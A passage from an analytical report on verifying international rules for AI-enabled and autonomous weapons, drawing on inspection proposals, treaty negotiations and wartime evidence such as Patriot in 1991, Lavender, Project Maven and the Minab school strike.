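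Inspectors could also look for chips designed for AI. If a large, fast drone has no such chip, that would suggest it cannot choose targets on its own, but a small drone may be able to do so with an ordinary processor. Finding a chip would prove little, since a drone commanded by a person can use one to follow a target.

The army could still change the software after an inspection. Mittelsteadt suggests taking a fingerprint of the inspected code and checking the code against it on later visits. Between visits, a sensor on the drone could monitor its computer's faint radio emissions, which change when the computer runs different code. In one research project, this technique detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. But power lines, worn chips and radar jammers can also change the signal, and a drone near the front will encounter a lot of jamming. Every legitimate software update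 would also set off an alarm.

### Clues from the battlefield

Investigators can study a drone's behavior and wreckage without the army's cooperation. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) recommends putting more effort into this forensic work. A drone that reacts faster than a person could, or hundreds of drones that adapt together to events, may be operating without human control. Wreckage can contain flight logs, images and video. The lack of any means of receiving commands is strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously, and intercepted orders may support the same conclusion.

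Each clue has an innocent explanation or a countermeasure. A drone without a receiver, or a large group of drones, may have been flying to fixed coordinates that a person entered before launch. Armies can encrypt a drone's memory or make it destroy itself. The wrecks of the two identical drones would contain the same receiver and chips, so investigators would need the software or the logs.

The evidence in the best-known suspected case is inconclusive. In 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems were capable of it. Kallenborn does not expect forensics to catch every violation, but hopes it can help deter the worst ones and strengthen norms about responsible use.

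### The Oxford assessment

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), by a large group led from Oxford University, compares how well states could verify various agreements on AI. The group thinks states could learn to verify rules for computing in data centres within about five years of serious effort. It rates the prospects for regulating AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still only "limited" after the same effort.

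Data centres stay in one place, and states could build special facilities to check what happens inside them. Weapons move around, and nearly any detail of their design could help an enemy. Harack and colleagues consider four ways to verify rules about such devices:

| What the army would prove | Main obstacles |
|---|---|
| The AI cannot control certain functions, such as firing | Inspectors learn about the design, and a remote computer could send the order |
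| The onboard computer is too weak for full autonomy | Inspectors learn about the design |
| The drone contains an approved AI model | The necessary hardware does not exist yet, and locking the model in could prevent updates |
| The army used the drone within the rules | Inspectors learn about operations, and long delays reduce trust |

The last approach includes Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records. Harack and colleagues say these need no speculative technology, but they question whether drones on long missions could store enough data and whether records kept at a military base would accurately show what the weapon did. Ideally, a computer would check the records and show inspectors only the result, but turning the laws of war into rules a computer can apply would be extremely difficult. Human inspectors would therefore have to watch the videos and would inevitably learn about the army's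 equipment and personnel.

Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that a treaty would require detailed checks on very sensitive military systems. This makes their favourable conclusions more reliable but their unfavourable ones less so. States might accept a narrower check, such as opening a few hundred records after a year to confirm that each contains an operator's command. The exchange of missile recordings under START is a partial precedent, though those recordings came from tests rather than combat.

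### Human control and safety are different claims

A record can prove that someone ordered an attack without showing that the target was military. If an operator approved all 198 flags from the target recogniser that was wrong half the time in a town, the army would have a valid record of human control for every attack, including the 99 on civilian objects.

A weapon can also be safe without a person approving each shot. Altmann would exempt close-in defences such as Phalanx, an American gun that shoots down incoming missiles automatically. Such a weapon may be safe in waters where only missiles approach a ship that fast.

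Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's recognition, and otherwise to hold fire. The sealed video would help inspectors judge whether this was possible. It would also help them judge how long the operator took to decide, since someone who approves every target within two seconds is probably trusting the software.

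The same records could provide some evidence about safety if the treaty let inspectors look for it. If inspectors opened 300 records at random and established that none showed an attack on a civilian vehicle, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of such attacks at 1%. But a treaty about human control would not necessarily give inspectors that right, so states that want assurance about safety will have to negotiate for it separately. The video might also be too poor to identify the target.

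### Voluntary steps before a treaty

States can start keeping sealed records before a treaty exists. Altmann suggests using them as a confidence-building measure, with a trusted intermediary holding the fingerprints and confirming on request that a recording is authentic. Armies could also exchange photographs and dimensions of their remotely controlled weapons, as they do for tanks under the Vienna Document, and invite observers to exercises.

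An army that volunteered would still choose which records to open, and it would probably choose those that cleared it. But a fingerprint would show outsiders that the army had a recording of a disputed attack. It could not plausibly deny having the recording, so outsiders would learn more from its silence. The army might still have good security reasons for keeping the recording closed, though these should weaken with time.

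The main voluntary agreement is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. It calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life, legal reviews, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly. It also calls for development methods and documentation to be open to audit by a state's own defence personnel, rather than outsiders.

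The declaration does not provide for inspections or require states to publish test results. Like the exchanges of practice on legal reviews, it may help a government that wants better procedures. Legislators can also quote it when they question ministers.

### Where the Geneva talks stand

The Geneva talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states, and they run by consensus. In early September 2026, the expert group agreed on a report that included a description of autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

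At a review conference that ended on 21 November, the members did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. They gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to develop an "international instrument" and put off deciding whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference's president called the outcome a "significant step forward", but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

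The draft texts cover testing and review, but mostly as tasks for each state. According to a UN transcript, the chair found broad agreement that testing and evaluation are important for understanding what a weapon can and cannot do. In another, a delegation supports provisions on reliability, predictability and traceability, and on legal reviews, including after substantial modifications. But *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants in a January consultation objected that the draft made legal reviews, testing and training recommendations rather than obligations. None of the provisions discussed would let one state see another's test results.

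The January draft also let states develop and acquire prohibited weapons for training and for working on countermeasures. The chair said this exception came from the treaty banning cluster munitions, but one participant pointed out that the draft omitted that treaty's reporting and transparency obligations. If the exception stays in the text, an inspector who finds a prohibited drone will also have to establish what the army intended to do with it.

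Whether a treaty could be checked depends largely on how its text describes the human role. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that in March the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations considered this too weak to protect civilians. It would also be almost impossible to check, because no recording can establish good faith. A rule that a named operator must see and then approve each target would give inspectors something definite to look for.

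Company contracts have similar problems with wording. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI then reached an agreement with the Pentagon that reportedly bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes that policy, so it could narrow the restriction without breaking the contract.

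### Whether an uncheckable rule is worth having

A rule that nobody can check may restrain only the states that choose to obey it. Altmann warns that even an honest state will be tempted to keep forbidden weapons if it fears that its rivals have kept theirs. The temptation is strong with autonomous weapons because they can fire within a fraction of a second, while a remote operator is still waiting for the video. The Soviet germ-weapons programme shows how badly a ban without inspectors can fail. Most states bound by Article 36 also appear to ignore their duty to review new weapons.

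Supporters of a ban can point to better examples. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, although neither ban has compliance measures. This is only moderately encouraging, because armies gave up little when they renounced either weapon. The landmine ban may be a closer comparison, since many armies valued mines. An independent group of campaigners and researchers became that treaty's unofficial monitor.

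Gubrud and Altmann would require treaty members to make violations a crime and oblige soldiers and citizens to report them. A government that wanted to cheat would then need its programmers, testers and crews to stay silent. Gubrud and Altmann also argue that a powerful autonomous weapon would need large-scale testing, which is difficult to hide. That argument has weakened since 2013, because armies can test much of the software in simulators, or openly in drones that a person still commands.

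Demands for perfect verification can also be an excuse for rejecting a treaty. In 1999, the US Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, partly because of doubts about verification. Experts studied the technical issues in 2002 and 2012, but the United States still has not ratified the treaty.

Mittelsteadt adopts the more practical standard that American officials applied to nuclear treaties, which is to catch significant violations in time to respond. Sealed records and wreckage might come reasonably close to meeting that standard for short-range drones that attack individual soldiers or vehicles. An army that secretly removed the operator from some of these drones would gain an advantage, but probably not a decisive one, and it would risk exposure for as long as the war lasted.

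Gubrud and Altmann think their measures would be enough for weapons aimed at people and non-strategic military targets, but that states may need stronger ones for strategic threats. One such threat would be a hidden swarm that could destroy a rival's air defences in the first hour of a war. Inspectors who opened the records a year later would be too late to prevent the attack.

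## What performance in war, accidents and leaks reveal

Once an army uses a weapon in war, it loses some control over the evidence about that weapon. Witnesses film the attack, debris is left behind, soldiers talk to journalists, and a court may order the release of a file years later. Outsiders can study all of this without permission. But they usually get it after people have died, and it often shows what the weapon hit without showing why.

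### Patriot against the Scuds in 1991

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American Patriot system became the first missile defence to face a ballistic-missile attack when Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. About 80 Scuds reached or came near the two countries, and Patriot batteries fired at about 44 of them. Television audiences saw bright explosions in the night sky, and officials described the defence as nearly perfect.

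The American Physical Society later appointed a panel of physicists to examine the dispute over Patriot's performance. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) sets out the panel's findings. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* also traces how the claims of Patriot's success shrank.

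| When | Who | Share of engaged Scuds | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the war | Officials | 100% | Successes |
| March 1991 | Army | 96% | Successes |
| May 1991 | Army | 69% | Successes |
| April 1992 | Army | 59% | Successes: 40% in Israel, 70% in Saudi Arabia |
| April 1992 | Army | 25% | Warheads destroyed, with high confidence |
| September 1992 | GAO | 9% | Warheads destroyed, with strong evidence |

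The Army had little data. Patriot units normally ran without recorders, apparently because the Army feared they would cause malfunctions. Its analysts relied largely on the batteries' own computers and on searches for damage. A computer registered a probable kill when the interceptor exploded near the point where the target should have been, but the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which the explosion could destroy a warhead. The analysts also counted a lack of ground damage as evidence of success, although some units had never looked for any. One engineer investigated about a third of the Saudi engagements, days or weeks after the impacts.

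The claim of about 70% drew on a spreadsheet that summarised telephone calls to units and offices. In several cases, operators had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. Staff from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, helped the Army with the assessment, and the Army had paid the company $520,000 for its analysis. Hildreth (1992), of the Congressional Research Service, told the committee that by the Army's method Patriot might have destroyed one warhead.

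The Army then redid its study and claimed high confidence in about 11 kills. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence for only about four of these, or 9% of all engagements. The best evidence included a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it. The evidence for the other seven was weaker, such as radar data showing that an interceptor had come close. The auditors concluded that nobody could know Patriot's success rate, because the Army had not collected the data, though people sometimes quote the 9% as that rate.

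### Measuring a miss from television footage

Theodore Postol, the MIT physicist who later challenged the missile-defence test data, had meanwhile gone looking for evidence that the Army did not control. He and his colleague George Lewis collected news footage of the interceptions, much of it filmed from hotel roofs. In Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, they published the analysis, which works like this:

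1. A video camera takes 30 frames a second. Call the distance that the Scud appears to move between two frames *d*. At 2 kilometres a second, a Scud seen from the side moves about 67 metres.
2. In the first frame that shows Patriot's explosion, measure the gap between the Scud and the middle of the fireball. Call it *N* times *d*.
3. Patriot may have exploded at any moment since the previous frame, and the Scud can have moved at most *d* since then. So for a gap larger than *d*, the true miss distance is at least (*N* − 1)*d*. A flat picture can make this distance look shorter but not longer.

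Postol and Lewis counted an attempt as a clear miss only if *N* was at least 3, which means a miss of at least about 130 metres when seen from the side. Patriot had to explode within about 5 to 10 metres of a Scud to destroy it. They found 24 clear misses in 32 attempts. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud, so they looked for later signs, such as a flash on the ground that suggested the warhead had exploded. Across 29 engagements, they found no clear evidence that any warhead was destroyed. They scored 28 as failures and left one undecided because the Scud may have landed outside the defended area.

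Critics replied that ordinary cameras are too slow for this work. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at a Washington think tank, argued that a Scud moves so far between frames that even a perfect interception would look late. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) relayed experts' opinions that the tapes could not show how many Scuds Patriot had hit, but the auditors had not done their own technical review of the tapes.

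The physicists' panel rejected most of these objections. Zimmerman was right that the camera cannot measure a small miss, but the method allows for a full frame of movement, and the misses it counts are much larger than that. The panel did find a mistake by Lewis and Postol, who had written that air friction could explain why the falling Scuds glowed so brightly. The panel calculated that it could not. Even so, Sullivan and colleagues concluded that the Army should have used the footage.

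Israel had its own data. Moshe Arens, its former defence minister, and Dan Shomron, its wartime chief of staff, said in 1993 that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. The US Army's figures imply about six. An outsider can therefore be sure that the 96% figure was badly wrong and fairly sure that the 59% figure was much too high, but can't tell whether Patriot destroyed a few warheads or none.

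The panel used only unclassified material, and no party to the dispute, including the Army, ever said it needed a closed session to explain its findings. But missile defence is unusually easy to observe because the weapon and its target meet in the sky above cities full of reporters, whereas nobody can film software classifying a bus as a troop carrier.

An accident also showed the public at once that a defence system had failed, but only auditors with access to the system could explain why. On 25 February 1991, a Scud that a Patriot battery should have intercepted hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to an error in the tracking software that grew the longer a battery ran. After about 100 hours, the system's timing was off by roughly a third of a second, long enough for a Scud to travel more than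 500 metres, so the radar searched the wrong area. Two weeks before the attack, the Army had received Israeli data showing some loss of accuracy.

Makers of weapons other than Patriot also exaggerated. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) concluded that many claims about the F-117 aircraft, the Tomahawk missile and laser-guided bombs in the same war were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify.

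### A survey of bombed sites in Iraq

The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal used a method that would work better than video for investigating AI-assisted attacks. Between April 2016 and June 2017, they visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq, where an American-led coalition was fighting Islamic State. For their main estimate, published in the New York Times Magazine in November 2017, they tried to find every strike in three areas, whether or not anyone had reported deaths, and identified 103. They interviewed witnesses and local officials, photographed bomb fragments, compared satellite images, and gave the coalition the coordinates for its analysts to check against their records.

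Journalists examined 103 coalition strikes in three areas of Iraq and found that about 20, or one in five, had killed civilians. In about half of those deadly strikes, they could find no Islamic State target nearby. The coalition's own figure for Iraq was 89 strikes out of more than 14,000, or about one in 157. At that rate, fewer than one of the 103 strikes would be expected to have killed a civilian. The rate the journalists found was about 31 times the coalition's rate, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The three areas were not a random sample of Iraq, so the rate for the whole campaign may have been higher or lower than one in five.

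Other counts were also well above the official ones. The coalition said it had killed at least 841 civilians in 29,070 strikes in Iraq and Syria by January 2018, according to The Intercept (2018). A year later, Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, estimated more than 7,700 deaths in the two countries, while the Pentagon's estimate was below 1,300. The Intercept (2019) reported that one likely reason was that American staff very rarely interviewed witnesses and tended to accept only deaths visible on their own surveillance feeds. If an army uses the same cameras to choose targets and check its strikes, the checks are likely to miss people who were overlooked during targeting.

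Researchers could repeat the survey for AI-assisted strikes, but they would have to know which strikes used AI, which is normally secret. They would also need a comparison group of strikes planned without AI, and a much bigger sample. If AI cut the share of strikes that kill civilians from 20% to 10%, they would have to visit about 200 strikes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If AI cut the share only to 15%, they would need about 900 of each. Commanders may also use AI for different targets, such as ones that appear suddenly, so a difference in deaths could come from the targets rather than the software.

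The armed force could help outsiders without releasing anything sensitive about how the system works. It could publish a list of past strikes, with the date and coordinates of each and whether AI assisted. An enemy would learn little from such a list a few years after the strikes.

### Lavender's 90%

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israel's Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the war, staff had checked several hundred of the system's selections by hand, found it 90% accurate, and won approval to use its lists widely. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

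If the account is right, the 90% is a measure of precision, because the staff checked people whom the software had already flagged. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked would have been marked wrongly, though the system did not mark all of them at once and the army did not attack everyone it marked. A sample of 300 would put the precision between about 86% and 93%, so sampling error is a minor problem. A bigger one is that the army's own staff decided who counted as a militant. The officers also said the threshold for flagging people moved up and down, and a figure measured at one threshold does not apply at another.

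The Israeli army replied that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must check independently that each target is lawful. These statements conflict with the officers' account less than they first appear to. A spokesman could call software that combines intelligence and ranks people a "database" even if officers with 20 seconds to review each target use it to generate targets.

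The army says that some such system exists, but the public has only anonymous testimony about how accurate it was and how people used it. The six insiders' accounts broadly agree and do not flatter the insiders themselves, which makes them fairly good evidence that colleagues quoted an accuracy figure of 90%. The accounts are much weaker evidence that the figure was correct, because none of the six has published the sample behind it.

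### Project Maven and the school in Minab

The main American targeting software came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to apply machine learning to surveillance images. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are more useful than an assurance that the software works, but newer versions may do better or worse.

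The public may not learn for years that software had any part in a strike. In October 2019, three farm workers were driving home near the Syrian hideout of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi while American special forces raided it. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that the Maven software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Two of the men died and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

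The software may have worked as its designers intended, since there was a vehicle. A person then had to judge whether it was a threat. Shabibi argues that there is no evidence that Maven has reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a fair answer to officials who say it has. The rise in deaths cited in the headline is a weaker argument, because a change in where and how hard the military was fighting could also have caused it.

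On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and blamed two American cruise missiles. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

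American responsibility for the attack is well established. Two officials told The Intercept within two weeks of the attack that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, although President Trump had suggested otherwise (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). The Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack from video, open sources and interviews. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) notes that the weapon was a Tomahawk, which only the United States was firing in that war, and that in May the American regional commander linked the strike to an American missile.

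The likely cause is an outdated target record. The school shares a block with buildings that Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy used, and officials told several news organisations that the military's records still listed the site as a Guard facility. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that public information also identified a school there. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that a note identifying the school never reached the targeting database.

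AI's role is much less certain. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports statements by senior officials that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets in Iran, but these do not establish what the software did with this target. Bloomberg's sources, as summarised by EconoTimes, say that Maven included the site in its first-day recommendations, that some staff trusted the recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. CNN's sources say that the targeting platform displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that people ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

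If all of this is true, blaming the mistake on the AI alone or on people alone would be a poor summary. Any planner, human or machine, who trusted the old record could have proposed the school as a target. The software gave at least one useful warning. But Bloomberg's sources also say that it cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and someone might have used those hours to look at a newer photograph. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but that is weak evidence that the human had a fair chance to notice the mistake. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September made much the same point about human approval.

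To divide the responsibility properly, an investigator would need to know which records the software read, what it displayed, when the warnings appeared and how long each reviewer spent on the site. The investigator could then correct the old record, run the software again and see whether it still recommended the school. Only the Pentagon has the material for this. Its investigators passed their findings to the regional command in April, according to CNN reporting carried by KEYT, and an official blamed the delay since then on failures that went back years. Lawmakers demanded in July that the findings be published (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The findings were still secret in late October, by which time Bloomberg had reported that officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections.

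### What a supplier can see

Some of the people who know most about a military AI system work for the company that built its model. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes how the dispute began.

In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic said its model, Claude, was the only leading model on the department's classified systems, where staff used it for tasks including intelligence analysis and operational planning. In January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with some help from Claude. Anthropic reportedly asked the Pentagon how it was using the models.

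The question seems to have worried officials, who feared the company might try to restrict some operations. They asked AI companies to permit the use of their systems for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to adapt its rules but refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". On 27 February, the day before the Minab strike, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Secretary Hegseth then had the company designated a supply-chain risk and allowed up to six months to phase out its technology. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

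Both sides had reasonable worries. An army cannot plan a war around a supplier that may object halfway through, and a supplier will not want its product in a weapon it considers unreliable. The fact that Anthropic had to ask matters more to outsiders. A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually monitor how customers use it, but on a secret network the questions, answers and mistakes stay with the armed force. Months later, according to Amnesty International USA, Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used his company's software to choose targets in Iran.

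A supplier can still give evidence about the model itself, including its general weaknesses, its results in the company's own tests and the uses the contract allows. Amodei's warning was believable partly because he risked losing a large customer by giving it, though a reputation for caution also has commercial value. The warning was a general judgment about leading AI systems and included no failure rate. The Congressional Research Service adds that nobody has publicly established that the Pentagon uses Claude, or any similar model, inside an autonomous weapon.

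A contract could entitle the supplier to regular counts of how often staff rejected the model's answers or reported an error, even if the supplier never saw the answers. The supplier could then give better evidence about how the model performs. The counts would also help it fix faults, which should appeal to the armed force too.

### Whistleblowers and information requests

Leaked documents can be better evidence than leaked opinions, since outsiders can analyse the figures in them. Daniel Hale, a former American intelligence analyst, gave journalists secret papers on the drone war. The papers showed that in one five-month period of an operation in Afghanistan, nearly 90% of the people killed in air strikes were not the intended targets. A judge sentenced Hale to 45 months in prison in 2021. American law gives some protection to people who take complaints involving secret information to an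 inspector general or a congressional committee, but very little to those who go to the press.

Leakers also choose what to leak. Outsiders learned of the HX-2's poor hit rate from a leaked Ukrainian paper, but they cannot tell whether another paper recorded a better month.

Information requests are safer than field surveys but much slower. After her survey in Iraq, Khan used requests and lawsuits to obtain more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties. She had begun asking in 2017, and the New York Times published the results at the end of 2021. The files let outsiders study causes of error, such as misidentified people and hasty checks, that often can't be determined by visiting a strike site. But American law exempts properly classified information from disclosure, so a request for the failure rate of a current weapon will almost certainly fail. Requests work better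 for meeting minutes, contracts, policies and records of old incidents.

### Errors that outsiders never see

The world learned of the Minab strike within hours because it killed so many children in one place. Attacks that kill two men on a country road are easier to miss, so the known cases are a biased sample of the errors. Suppose outsiders know of five wrongful attacks among 5,000 that used a system. If they hear of every wrongful attack, the error rate is 1 in 1,000. If they hear of only one in ten, it is 1 in 100. They rarely know which rate is closer to the truth, and often do not know the total number of attacks either.

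Successes are just as hard to count. If a commander calls off an attack on a bus because of a software warning, there is no wreckage or witness, and the armed force may not want to explain how it knew. An outside record made up of disasters therefore understates how well a good system performs. It also leaves out near misses, which the incident repository in the Senate's draft defence bill is meant to collect.

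Even a perfect outside record would be slow to reveal rare errors. If a system attacks the wrong target once in every 1,000 attacks on average, there is an even chance that it will carry out almost 700 attacks before its first mistake.
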